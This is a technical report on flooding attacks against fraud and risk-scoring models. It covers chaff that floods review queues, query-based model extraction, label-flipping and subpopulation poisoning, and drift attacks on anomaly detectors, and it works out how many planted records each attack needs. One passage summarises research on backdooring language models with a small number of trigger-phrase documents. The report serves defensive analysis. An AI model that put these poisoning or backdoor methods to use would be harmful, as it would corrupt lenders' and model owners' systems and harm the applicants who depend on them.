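# High-volume coordinated attacks on AI fraud and risk-assessment models

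## How a risk model works and where high volume can harm it

Banks, lenders, insurers and public bodies receive far more payments, applications and claims than their staff can read, so they use software to sort them first. At its core is a risk model, a statistical model that scores each transaction, application or claim on how likely it is to be fraudulent or to cause a loss. The organisation sets a threshold and either declines cases that score above it or sends them to a person. In a foreword to *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* by Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), Matt Berninger cites a Nasdaq estimate that financial fraud cost $579 billion in 2025.

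A fraudster usually wants a risk model to give a low score to one bad transaction. In a flooding attack, by contrast, one party uses many accounts or software agents under its control to send misleading or contradictory inputs in bulk, and the effect depends on how many it sends. The attacker may want to make the model useless for everybody, or to weaken the system around it until particular frauds get through. Whether the attack can succeed depends on what the system does with the inputs it receives.

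### One loan application, from form to label

A hypothetical applicant asks an online lender for a €5,000 loan. The form supplies raw fields: name, address, date of birth, income, employer and bank account. The browser sends a few more, such as a device identifier and a network address.

Most of these fields mean little on their own, so the lender's software combines them with earlier records into aggregated features, such as the number of applications from the same device in the past hour or the number of different names that have used the same bank account. Two applications from one laptop in an hour may come from a couple comparing offers, but forty probably have another explanation. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) explains that card-fraud systems usually use such features because a pattern of behaviour shows up only across several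 transactions.

The model turns the features into a score, say 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. This lender has two thresholds. It refuses applications that score above 0.9 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to the review queue, the list of flagged cases waiting for a human decision. An investigator calls the employer, finds nothing wrong and approves the loan.

Weeks later, the lender has good evidence of whether an application was genuine, because the borrower starts repaying or misses every payment, or the real owner of the name complains. The lender then labels the record "genuine" or "fraud" and adds it to the data it will use to retrain the model. It has to retrain because customers' habits and fraudsters' methods change. Refused applications usually never get a repayment label, since nobody finds out whether those applicants would have repaid.

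The model's parameters stay fixed between retrainings, so a thousand unusual applications on Wednesday do not change the score that a given set of features will get on Thursday. The aggregated features, however, can change within minutes. If forty fraudulent applications came from a computer in a public library, the next honest applicant to use it is also scored with a count of forty. Some systems update their parameters continuously, which reduces this difference in speed. Lunghi and colleagues mention a similar feature in card payments, the recent number of frauds at a payment terminal, which is the same for every customer of that terminal. Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices* (2023) lists disrupted risk management models among the harms of enumeration, the bulk submission of guessed card details. Contaminated counts are one plausible cause of that disruption.

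The same counts can also expose the attacker, because a burst of applications from one device is one of the easiest patterns for a risk model to detect. A serious flooding attack therefore needs Sybil identities, many accounts that look independent but belong to one party, spread over enough devices and addresses that no single count stands out. The attacker also needs them to get around rate limits, which many services use to cap how many requests one account, device, address or card may make in a given period.

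### Errors and the base rate

A false positive is a genuine case that the model flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent case that it passes. The base rate is the share of all cases that are fraudulent. The numbers below are for a hypothetical lender with 100,000 applications and a base rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
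| Genuine | 1,980 (false positives) | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

This is a decent model. It catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags only 2% of genuine applicants. Yet 71% of the cases it flags are genuine, simply because there are so many more honest applicants to be wrong about. If $b$ is the base rate, $t$ the share of frauds caught and $f$ the share of genuine cases flagged, then the share of flagged cases that are really fraudulent is

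$$\frac{bt}{bt+(1-b)f}$$

which comes to 29% here. With the same model and a base rate of 0.1%, it drops to about 4%.

Now suppose an attacker sends 5,000 extra applications, each built to be flagged rather than to win a loan. The queue grows from 2,780 cases to 7,780. The 800 frauds the investigators were looking for are still in it, but they now make up 10% of the queue instead of 29%. A test of the model's accuracy on the original applicants would show no change. The damage comes afterwards, when the lender has to deal with the longer queue. It can hire more people, let applicants wait, or raise the threshold, which weakens its own fraud detection by producing more false negatives.

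### Where the volume lands

Whoever submits an application learns something from the response, whether it is an approval, a refusal or a request for more documents. An input whose response the sender can observe is called a query, and enough queries reveal roughly what the model accepts. Lunghi and colleagues describe a crude version of this for cards, in which a fraudster compromises several cards, makes many transactions, loses some cards to blocking and draws conclusions from the rest. In a more refined version, the attacker uses the responses to train a substitute model and studies that instead. Neither method damages the original model, but both make the attacker better at evasion, which means shaping an input so that a trained model scores it wrongly.

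Lunghi and colleagues give several reasons to think that probing a bank's fraud model is harder than probing an image classifier. Each card costs money, and the attacker cannot see many of the aggregated features. A transaction that is approved today may still lead to a blocked card once an investigator reviews it, so the attacker cannot rely on an approval. The bank may also retrain the model while the attacker is still studying it. But most of these obstacles shrink as the attacker's budget grows. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a fraudster with an unlimited supply of cards could use each card once, ignore the delayed blocking, and finish before the model changed. Nobody has unlimited cards, and they leave open how many would make the threat realistic, so it is unclear whether high volume is a practical threat here or only a theoretical one.

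A slower method is poisoning, in which an attacker gets misleading records into the data from which the lender trains or retrains its model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), traces the first poisoning attacks to work on computer-worm signatures in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that poisoning would work for payment fraud, because production systems process so many transactions a day that even numerous fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough to matter. But they add that retraining can give the most recent data disproportionate weight, so an attacker may need to outweigh only that data and not the whole history. The experiments on bank models discussed later bear on which of these considerations matters more.

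Computing capacity is a more familiar target. Every score takes processor time, and so do the database lookups behind the aggregated features. If requests arrive faster than the system can serve them, honest applicants wait, or the lender has to decide without a score. The attacker doesn't need to understand the model, but some attacks do exploit it. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which require only the ability to submit queries. Researchers have developed them for neural networks that process images and language. These attacks can use fewer inputs because each one takes a lot of computation to process.

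The remaining limit is the investigators. They work at human speed, and the lender cannot double their number overnight the way it can rent more servers. Inputs sent only to trigger alerts and waste the defender's effort are called chaff, after the metal strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar. The 5,000 applications in the example above were chaff. Chaff can fill the investigators' queue even if the model is right about every application.

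### Two meanings of "conflicting inputs"

A model with fixed parameters scores each set of features without comparing it to the last one, so contradictory data cannot by itself confuse the model. Flooding attacks are still often described as sending "conflicting" or "contradictory" data. This description has two workable meanings, which concern different parts of the system.

One is near-identical records with opposite labels. These do their damage in retraining. Suppose that the training data contain 40 records with almost the same features, 38 of them labelled as fraud. A common training method picks the score $s$ that minimises

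$$-38\log s-2\log(1-s)$$

and if the model is flexible enough to treat this group separately, the answer is just the proportion of frauds, $s=38/40=0.95$. The lender refuses such applications. Now an attacker adds 40 lookalikes labelled "genuine". The proportion becomes 38 out of 80 and the score falls to 0.475, below the lender's review threshold, so that the next real fraud of this type gets a loan with no human check. What counts in this calculation is the size of the group, which may be tiny compared with the full training set.

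Getting the labels is difficult because the lender marks a record "genuine" after seeing repayments. At a score of 0.95 the lender would refuse the lookalikes, and refused applications produce no repayment label. The attacker would therefore have to submit applications different enough to be approved but similar enough to lower the score, and then repay the loans. This is possible in principle, but it is slow and ties up capital. Someone with access to the lender's records could skip these steps, but that is a break-in and has little to do with volume.

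The other meaning of "conflicting input" is a record on which the models in an ensemble disagree. An ensemble is several models whose outputs the lender combines into one decision. Suppose one model looks at device history and returns 0.95, while another looks at income and employment and returns 0.15. The average is 0.55, and the case goes to the review queue. No label is involved and no parameter changes, so the harm is extra work for investigators, and a flood of such records amounts to chaff. The amount of harm depends on how the lender combines the scores. A lender that acts on the highest score would refuse the application outright, which would take no staff time but would also turn away more honest people.

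### What the official vocabularies call these attacks

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. In an availability attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, someone deliberately interferes with a system so that other people or programs can't rely on getting a timely answer from it. For a lender, this disrupts the service for all applicants. An integrity attack interferes with the system to make it "produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective", so the lender's model misjudges the cases the attacker has chosen. NIST classifies stealing a model through queries as a privacy attack. Barreno and colleagues also distinguished availability from integrity in their 2010 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and NIST presents its own scheme as an effort to unify existing ones.

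Poisoning is an availability attack if it degrades the retrained model generally, and an integrity attack if it is designed to let one type of fraud pass. Queries are also hard to classify, since the same stream could be used to copy the model, find an evasion, or exhaust the servers. NIST's index of availability attacks on predictive systems covers poisoning and energy-latency attacks but has no entry for exhausting the human reviewers. NIST also leaves conventional attacks on the underlying platform to other cybersecurity taxonomies. Much of what a flooding attack might do to a lender therefore fits NIST's scheme poorly or falls outside it.

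ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, comes closer. The American non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains it, with contributions from companies including Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. MITRE rates the evidence for each technique, and its *Updates* (2025) defines the ratings. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The table lists the relevant entries from the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026).

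| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Part of the lender's system | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | Raises the number of detections so that analysts waste time on them | Review queue | Feasible |
| Excessive Queries | Sends ordinary requests in such numbers that costs and delays rise | Computing capacity | Feasible |
| Denial of AI Service | Floods the system, or sends inputs that take heavy computation | Computing capacity | Demonstrated |
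| Erode AI Model Integrity | Degrades performance over time until the organisation loses confidence and does the work by hand | Model and staff | Realized |
| Training Data Poisoning | Manipulates training records, labels or feedback | Retraining | Realized |
| Extract AI Model | Queries a model repeatedly to build a working copy | Responses to applicants | Realized |

A "Realized" rating in the last column means that somebody has used the technique against an AI system, but not necessarily a risk model, because MITRE applies all six entries to predictive, generative and agentic AI. The definition of eroded integrity also does not mention large numbers of inputs. Denial of AI service covers both floods of inputs and a few inputs that each take a lot of computation, and its rating does not separate the two. Excessive queries, the entry specifically about the number of inputs, has a lower rating.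 Chaff, the closest match to a flood aimed at a fraud team, has only the research-level rating.

MITRE has a separate vocabulary for fraud, the Fight Fraud Framework of April 2026, which Bergeron and colleagues built from incidents that banks had observed. In another of its forewords, Dan Stiving, a head of cybercrime and fraud intelligence, writes that criminals work together to probe institutions' defences and scale up as soon as they find an opening, sometimes within hours. He gives no figures, but his account as a practitioner suggests that coordination and volume already go together in ordinary fraud. He describes criminals using volume to exploit an opening they have already found, whereas a flooding attack would need volume to create one.

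The term "swarm attack" appears in warnings about groups of AI agents, but it has no settled technical meaning, and NIST's index has no entry for it. It could mean that the agents are probing or poisoning a model, overloading servers, or overwhelming reviewers.

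## Theory: what share of the training data an attacker needs

How many bad records an attacker needs to get into the training data depends on the attacker's goal. To make a model worse in general, the attacker needs bad records in proportion to all the honest training data. To get one type of fraud approved, the attacker only has to outweigh the honest records that look like that fraud, and there may be just a few hundred of them. Lunghi and colleagues doubted that fraudsters could get enough records into a payment system's training data to matter, but the second kind of attack may need relatively few.

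### The malicious-error limit

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) analyzes what share of bad examples a learning algorithm can tolerate if an adversary chooses them. In the paper's model, the algorithm has to separate two types of case, which for a lender would be fraudulent and genuine applications, and it can request examples of either type. Each request returns a correct example, drawn at random from the real cases of that type, except that with probability $\beta$ the adversary supplies anything they like instead. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distributions that correct examples are drawn from, and the algorithm's internal state. To succeed, the algorithm must, with high probability, find a rule that misses less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the frauds and wrongly flags less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of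 the genuine cases.

Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee this unless

$$\beta<\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The proof requires only a mild condition on the set of candidate rules, which every set studied in the paper meets. For an error target of 1%, the limit is $0.01/1.01$, or about 0.99%, which is one bad example for every 100 honest ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 applications, an attacker would reach this limit by adding 10 bad records to the 1,000 frauds and 990 to the 99,000 genuine cases.

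The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same training data. In the first world, for example, new phone numbers appear in 1% of frauds and no genuine applications, while new addresses appear in 1% of genuine applications and no frauds. In the second world, phone numbers and addresses swap roles. The adversary in the first world adds a fake application with a new address, labelled fraud, for each real fraud with a new phone number. They also add a fake application with a new phone number, labelled genuine, for each genuine application with a new address. New phone numbers and new addresses are then equally common among applications labelled fraud, and also among those labelled genuine. The adversary in the second world does the same with the roles swapped, so the training data are identical. Whatever rule the algorithm learns from these data, it misclassifies at least 1% of the frauds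 or at least 1% of the genuine applications in at least one of the worlds.

More data cannot fix this, since a larger sample from either world still looks the same. The limit is therefore a share of the data rather than a fixed number of bad records. An attacker who can place 1,000 records reaches the limit at a lender with 100,000 honest ones, but only about a tenth of the limit at a lender with a million.

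Attackers who stay below the limit can still force the algorithm to use many more examples. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, if the share of bad examples is below the limit by $\Delta$, the algorithm needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2+d/\Delta$ examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error rate and $d$ measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is. With a 1% target, and ignoring constants, the first term is 10,000 when the gap is 0.1 percentage points and a million when it is 0.01 points.

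These results concern the worst case, so a real fraud model won't necessarily break at 0.99%. Real attackers don't know the internal state of the lender's algorithm, and real applications may not contain two rare groups that balance so neatly. But a model may also fail at a share below the limit. Kearns and Li showed that, for a finite set of rules and a large enough sample, an algorithm can tolerate any share below $\varepsilon/4$, which is 0.25% for a 1% target. The algorithm searches for a rule that disagrees with very few examples of either type, which may take impractically long. Off-the-shelf training methods don't have this guarantee.

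Random errors are much easier to tolerate than errors an adversary chooses. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts adversarial errors with a benign kind in which each label flips independently with some probability below one half. Kearns and Li cite a proof by Angluin and Laird that, for some sets of rules, efficient algorithms can cope with such random flips at rates approaching one half. A careless investigator who mislabels 5% of cases at random may therefore do less harm than an attacker who controls 1% of them.

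Algorithms that learn from only one type of example are even more fragile. Kearns and Li considered rules that flag a case when it has a particular combination of yes-or-no features. If there are $n$ features and the algorithm sees only positive examples, the share of corrupted examples it can tolerate is below $\varepsilon/(n-1)$. With 21 features and a 1% target error rate, that is 0.05%. This matters to fraud teams because anomaly detectors usually learn only from normal cases.

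### Conflicting labels in one region

The limit applies to the error rate over all cases. An attacker who wants a particular type of fraud to pass has an easier job, as the earlier example with 40 lookalikes suggested. Consider a larger group, a region of very similar records that holds 900 frauds and 100 legitimate cases. A model flexible enough to treat the region separately estimates a fraud rate of 0.9. If the attacker gets $m$ matching records into the training data with the label "legitimate", the estimate falls to

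$$\frac{900}{1000+m}$$

which reaches 0.5 at $m=800$. In general, if the region has $N$ honest records of which $F$ are frauds, and the lender acts on scores above a threshold $\tau$, the attacker needs

$$m=\frac{F}{\tau}-N$$

records to bring the region down to the threshold. The choice of threshold makes a big difference. At $\tau=0.1$ the attacker needs 8,000 records, and at $\tau=0.01$ they need 89,000, although a lender with a threshold that low would flag a lot of honest people.

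$N$ depends on how many honest records arrive each month and how many months of data the lender trains on. The table assumes 90% of the region's honest records are frauds and the threshold is 0.5.

| Honest records in the region per month | $m$ for a 1-month window | 3-month window | 12-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 200 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 2,400 | 9,600 |
| 4,000 | 3,200 | 9,600 | 38,400 |

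A long training window protects well against a sudden burst of bad records, but it mostly just delays a patient attacker. With 1,000 honest records a month, 800 bad records a month are enough for any window length, provided that the attacker keeps going for the whole window. A twelve-month window gives the lender a year to notice the attack, compared with a month for a one-month window. But it also makes the model slower to adapt when real fraud changes, and it keeps bad records in the training data for a year.

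This arithmetic also illustrates Lunghi and colleagues' point about recent data. Suppose the lender keeps its entire history but halves the weight of each record every month. The honest records in the region then have a total weight of $1000\times(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots)=2000$. An attacker needs 1,600 records in the latest month, no matter how many years of data the lender holds.

If the lender has a million records, 1% of them frauds, then 800 bad records are only 0.08% of the data, about a twelfth of the malicious-error limit for a 1% target. Yet a model that lets the region through misses 900 of 10,000 frauds, or 9%. This is consistent with Kearns and Li, because the tolerant algorithms in their proof check frauds and legitimate cases separately. They would keep flagging the region, because the 900 records there labelled "legitimate" (100 honest and 800 planted) are less than 0.1% of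 all records with that label, whereas the 900 frauds are 9% of all frauds. Ordinary training counts every record equally, so the 900 frauds and the 900 records labelled "legitimate" in the region cancel out. A lender could give frauds more weight in training, but that amounts to lowering the threshold and brings the same false alarms.

### When a fixed number is enough

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) tests attacks that target one group of records within a data set. The attacker can only add records to the training data. They don't know the exact training data or the model's parameters, but they have a separate data set of the same kind. The researchers ran the attack on images, text and tabular data. On one image collection, 126 added images made the model misclassify 74% of one group, while accuracy on everything else stayed about the same.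 On a collection of face images, 29 added images raised the error on one group by 50%. The earlier attacks they cite, which targeted overall accuracy, needed a relatively large share of the training data, such as 10% or 20%.

Vassilev and colleagues note in their summary of this work that the number of records such an attack needs is proportional to the size of the group. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under some assumptions, models that decide locally are inherently vulnerable. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, scores a case from the most similar past records. Honest records elsewhere in the data therefore do not affect a region's score, as in the calculation with 900 frauds.

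An attacker can poison a language model with a very small share of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

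This result is plausibly still compatible with the idea that the attacker's share is what counts, because honest text practically never contains the trigger, so clean data cannot dilute what the model learns about it. In the formula for $m$, this is the case where $N$ is close to zero. The attacker's share of the whole data set is negligible, but their share of the documents with the trigger is near 100%. The malicious-error limit does not apply to this attack, because the limit concerns error over all cases and the attack leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged.

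The figure of 250 can't safely be applied to fraud models, because Souly and colleagues studied only language models, whereas a lender's model learns from fixed fields with labels that arrive weeks later. But for fraud models too, it is weak reassurance that an attacker controls only 0.01% of the training data if the attacker can choose a part of the data with few honest records. A small share is much more reassuring if the attacker's goal is to spoil the model for all customers, since doing this by flipping labels may take a large percentage of the training data, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Later, this report gives figures for both goals from measured attacks on bank models.

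### A detector that updates itself

Some systems learn without fraud labels by modelling normal activity and flagging whatever is too far from it. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast an attacker can corrupt a simple detector of this kind. The detector stores a radius and a centre, which is the average of the normal data points. It flags a new point if its distance from the centre is greater than the radius. Otherwise, it accepts the point and moves the centre slightly towards it.

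The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious point that is now outside its boundary. They send points just inside the boundary, on the side facing the target. The detector accepts each one and shifts towards it, so the next point can be a little closer to the target. Kloft and Laskov assume that the detector starts from clean data, that the radius never changes and that the attacker always knows where the centre is. They measure the shift in radii. In the table, $n$ is the number of clean points at the start (which is also the size of the window, if there is one), and $i$ counts the updates during the attack. In the first two rows, every update comes from an attack point.

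| Setting | Shift towards the target, in radii |
|---|---|
| Detector keeps all old data, attacker sends all new data | at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ |
| Window of fixed size $n$, attacker sends all new data | $i/n$ |
| Fixed window, attacker sends a share $\nu$ of new data | on average at most $\dfrac{\nu}{1-\nu}$, for every $i$ |
| As above, but the detector can reject honest points and resets if it rejects more than a share $\alpha$ of them | on average at most $\dfrac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$, for every $i$ |

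The last three rows are for a detector that makes room for a new point by removing the current average. Removing a random old point gives the same result on average, and removing the oldest point is about as easy to exploit. Discarding the old point most similar to the new one keeps the data diverse, but in simulations the shift still grew linearly, and with many features the attack was even faster than against the simple rule.

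If the detector keeps all its data, each attack point has less effect than the one before. With $n=10{,}000$, a shift of three radii takes at least about 191,000 attack points if the detector keeps everything and 30,000 if it uses a window. The difference nearly disappears for small shifts: a tenth of a radius takes about 1,050 points without a window and 1,000 with one. Keeping all the data therefore hardly hinders an attacker whose fraud already looks almost normal, and it makes it harder for the detector to adapt to honest changes in behaviour.

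A cap on the attacker's share works differently, because it limits the total shift however much data the attacker sends. Each attack point moves the centre outwards by the same small step, while the honest points pull it back more strongly the further it has moved. These effects balance at an average shift of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, where $\nu$ is the attacker's share. With 5% of the data the attacker can move the centre by about 0.053 radii, and with 20% by 0.25. To achieve a shift of $D$ radii, an attacker must therefore supply at least a share $D/(1+D)$ of the data. Kearns and Li's limit has the same form for a similar reason, since in both cases the ratio of bad records to honest ones has to reach the size of the effect.

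The third row assumes, unrealistically, that the detector accepts every honest point even after the centre has moved away from it. In practice some honest points would fall outside the radius, and with fewer of them pulling the centre back, the attack would speed up. The fourth row allows for this. It assumes that the operator monitors the false positive rate and restores a safe earlier state if the rate exceeds $\alpha$, and that honest data are spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack. With $\nu=5\%$ and $\alpha=0.5\%$ the bound is 0.058 radii, slightly above the earlier 0.053. The false positive cap therefore preserves most of the protection gained by limiting the attacker's share, but that limit is still needed because the bound grows indefinitely as $\nu$ approaches 100%.

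Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, using 20 known exploits as the points that the attacker wanted the detector to accept. By their formula, the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. They then simulated attacks with the easiest and hardest exploits. The easiest worked with 6% of the traffic and failed with 4.5%, while the hardest worked with 16% and failed with 14%. The theory evidently describes this detector well, but fraud models are usually more complicated, and these results don't show that 5% is a typical figure for them.

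Still, the figures illustrate how much the victim's size matters. If an attacker needed 5.5% of the accepted data, they would have to add about 6 records a day at a lender that accepts 100, and about 58,000 a day at a payment company that accepts a million. Lunghi and colleagues' scepticism about poisoning seems well founded for the payment company, at least for an attack on the model as a whole, but it is much less convincing for the lender.

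### Volume that never reaches the training data

All of these calculations count only the records that the system learns from. Kloft and Laskov's detector ignores any point outside its radius, so even a million such points would not move the centre. Similarly, a lender's model learns nothing from refused applications, incomplete forms and duplicates if the lender discards them before retraining. If 1% of an attacker's submissions pass these filters, getting 800 records into the region takes 80,000 submissions, and the fraud team can investigate the other 79,200. A lender can also limit how many records it learns from per customer. With a limit of two, the attacker needs 400 Sybil identities that pass as separate people.

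Filters have weaknesses, though. Vassilev and colleagues explain that methods for cleaning training data rely on bad records looking different from normal ones, but the lookalikes in the region are there because they resemble real applications. Jagielski and colleagues tried several existing defences against their attack and found them limited. A filter that is too strict can even help the attacker. If 5% of incoming records are malicious and the filter removes half of the honest records but none of the malicious ones, the attacker's share of the training data rises to 9.5%.

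Surviving the filter is not enough if the labels come out wrong. Vassilev and colleagues treat control over labels as a separate capability, and point out that attackers often lack it because somebody else does the labelling. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the attacker's surviving records get the label "legitimate" and the rest get the label "fraud". In the region with 900 frauds, the number of surviving records that the attacker needs to reach a fraud rate of 0.5 becomes

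$$\frac{400}{q-0.5}$$

The attacker needs 800 records if every label goes their way and 1,600 if three quarters do. If only half do, no number is enough, because the share of the attacker's records labelled as fraud then equals the score they are trying to reach. To get 800 "legitimate" labels from the lender with the €5,000 loans, the attacker would have to borrow €4 million and repay it with interest. Labels are cheaper to get wherever an organisation treats a case as legitimate unless somebody complains.

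How the organisation updates its model also matters, because a detector that learns from every accepted point gives nobody a chance to step in. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and estimating the false positive rate before the detector learns from the data. If the rate is too high, the operator can switch off learning. Kloft and Laskov warn that setting the limit on this rate too low would keep learning switched off almost permanently. An attacker might exploit this by deliberately causing false alarms. The model would then not learn from the attacker's data, but it would also stop keeping up with new kinds of fraud.

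## Theory: when alerts exceed the capacity to review them

Even if a lender keeps almost all of a flood out of its training data, it still has to deal with the applications its model flags. Whether its investigators keep up depends on the arrival rate (alerts per day), the service rate (reviews per investigator per day) and the size of the team. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the number of alerts the whole team can review per day. When it exceeds 100%, the backlog grows for as long as the flood lasts.

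### A backlog that grows by 800 cases a day

Suppose that a lender receives 50,000 applications a day and its model flags 1,000 of them. A review takes 20 minutes on average, so an investigator can do 24 in an eight-hour day and a team of 50 can do 1,200. Boxma (2008), in *Stochastic Performance Modelling*, gives the condition for keeping a queue with $c$ servers under control as

$$\lambda E(B)<c$$

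where $\lambda$ is the arrival rate and $E(B)$ is the average time that one case takes. Here the alerts create enough work for $1000/24\approx 41.7$ investigators, which is a utilisation of 83%.

Now an attacker sends 10,000 extra applications a day, and the model flags 10% of them. The lender has 2,000 alerts a day, enough work for 83.3 investigators. Utilisation is 167%, and the backlog grows by 800 cases a day.

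If the team reviews cases in order of arrival, it still reviews every fraud, but with growing delays. After ten days the backlog is 8,000 cases and a newly flagged applicant waits almost seven days. When the flood stops, the team has only 200 spare reviews a day, so it needs another 40 days to catch up. Some honest applicants will go to another lender while they wait. A company that has to decide on card payments within seconds can't use this method.

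Suppose instead that the lender picks 1,200 of each day's alerts at random and never reviews the rest. Waits stay short, but the team reviews only 60% of the alerts. If 200 of the 1,000 ordinary alerts are real frauds, 80 of them go unreviewed each day, compared with none before the flood.

The attacker could disrupt reviews with far fewer than 10,000 applications. An extra 200 alerts a day would bring utilisation to 100%. That takes 2,000 applications a day if the model flags 10% of them, or 200 if it flags them all. Boxma notes that even at exactly 100%, the average queue grows without limit unless arrivals and reviews are perfectly regular, because the team can't recover the time it loses when the queue is empty. Delays also get worse well before that point. In standard models with random arrivals and review times, halving the spare capacity at least doubles the average wait. Going from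 1,000 alerts a day to 1,190 cuts the spare capacity from 200 reviews to 10, so the average wait becomes at least twenty times as long.

Attackers can also raise utilisation by making each case slower to review. If a chaff application takes 40 minutes to check, 100 a day use up all the team's spare time. The same problem can arise when software agents do the first round of checks. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* includes attacks that make AI agents produce many minor events or actions that a person has to review.

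### What to do with the cases nobody can review

Until the lender has hired 34 more investigators, it has to decide which cases to review and what to do with the others. It can choose cases by sampling or ranking, and approve or refuse the rest by default. Raising the threshold makes both decisions, because the lender approves every case that scores below it and reviews the others.

With random sampling, the 800 unreviewed cases consist of 400 chaff applications, 320 honest ones and 80 frauds. The table uses this mix for the two defaults.

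| Choice | Result per day | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold until 1,200 alerts remain | The lender approves the 800 lowest-scoring cases unseen | The lender, and people whose identities the fraudsters used |
| Review a random sample | 80 frauds and 320 honest applications get no review | Depends on the default |
| Rank by expected loss | No frauds go unreviewed if all the chaff ranks last, about 160 if it all ranks first | Depends on the default, but falls mainly on cases with small sums |
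| Approve by default | The lender approves 80 frauds and 400 chaff applications | The lender, and people whose identities the fraudsters used |
| Refuse by default | The lender refuses 320 honest applicants | Those applicants, and the lender through lost business |

Raising the threshold works well if the chaff scores just high enough to be flagged, because the chaff then drops out first. If the chaff scores higher than the real frauds, the lender mostly discards alerts for real frauds. Unlike sampling, a higher threshold also creates a range of scores in which a fraud is certain to get through.

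For loans of €5,000, approving 80 frauds costs up to €400,000 a day. The 400 approved chaff applications could cost another €2 million if the attacker collects the money, so approving by default can make chaff profitable. Refusing 320 honest applicants costs the lender €96,000 if each would have brought in €300 of profit. On these numbers the lender should refuse, but its accounts don't include the harm to someone who needed the loan to repair a car. Refusing also means that an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service has succeeded.

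The balance differs elsewhere. A card company may prefer to approve small payments, because a refused customer can use another card. If a public body refuses benefit claims by default, it harms people who may have no other income, but if it approves them by default, taxpayers pay for the false ones. The colleges discussed later, which received large numbers of false applicants, faced a similar choice. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that responding to every network alarm is expensive because most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless.

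### Precision and attention

Having enough staff may not solve the problem if investigators stop taking alerts seriously. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, starting from the same arithmetic as the earlier table of false positives and false negatives. He imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the detector catches both and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless events, it raises about one false alarm a day, and its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is about 66%. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and precision falls to about 2%.

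Catching more intrusions improves precision only slightly. With the lower false-alarm rate, a detector that catches 70% of intrusions has a precision of 58%, compared with 66% for one that catches them all. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits the usefulness of such a system.

Chaff lowers precision too, as in the earlier example with 5,000 extra applications. If the attacker adds $k$ chaff alerts to the lender's 1,000 ordinary ones, 200 of which are frauds, precision is

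$$\frac{200}{1000+k}$$

It starts at 20% and falls to 10% with 1,000 chaff alerts, 5% with 3,000 and 2% with 9,000. At a flag rate of 10%, generating 9,000 alerts takes 90,000 applications a day, nearly twice the number of honest applications.

Axelsson believed that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms if as few as half of them were false, even when there were few enough to check them all. He mentions an old burglars' rule that the time to get past an electronic alarm is during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. But no experiments on security staff existed at the time, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. His security officer also had other duties, whereas fraud investigators review alerts for a living and may tolerate many more false ones. His argument is therefore a reason to expect some loss of attention, but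 it can't be used to estimate how much.

*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models an operator with limited attention. The attacker hides real attacks among feints, and both trigger alerts. The longer the operator inspects an alert, the more likely they are to judge it correctly, but the next alert interrupts them. Software can help by highlighting only every second or third alert and leaving the others undecided.

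For example, suppose that alerts arrive every 10 minutes and a reliable decision takes 15. An operator who reviews every alert never has enough time. One who reviews every second alert has 20 minutes for each and gets about half of all alerts right. Reviewing every fifth alert gives the operator more time than they need and skips 80% of the cases. In Huang and Zhu's numerical results, too, risk was lowest at an intermediate level of deliberate inattention. The benefit of skipping alerts depends on hurried reviews being much less accurate than slow ones. A lender could check this by having a second investigator repeat some of the reviews.

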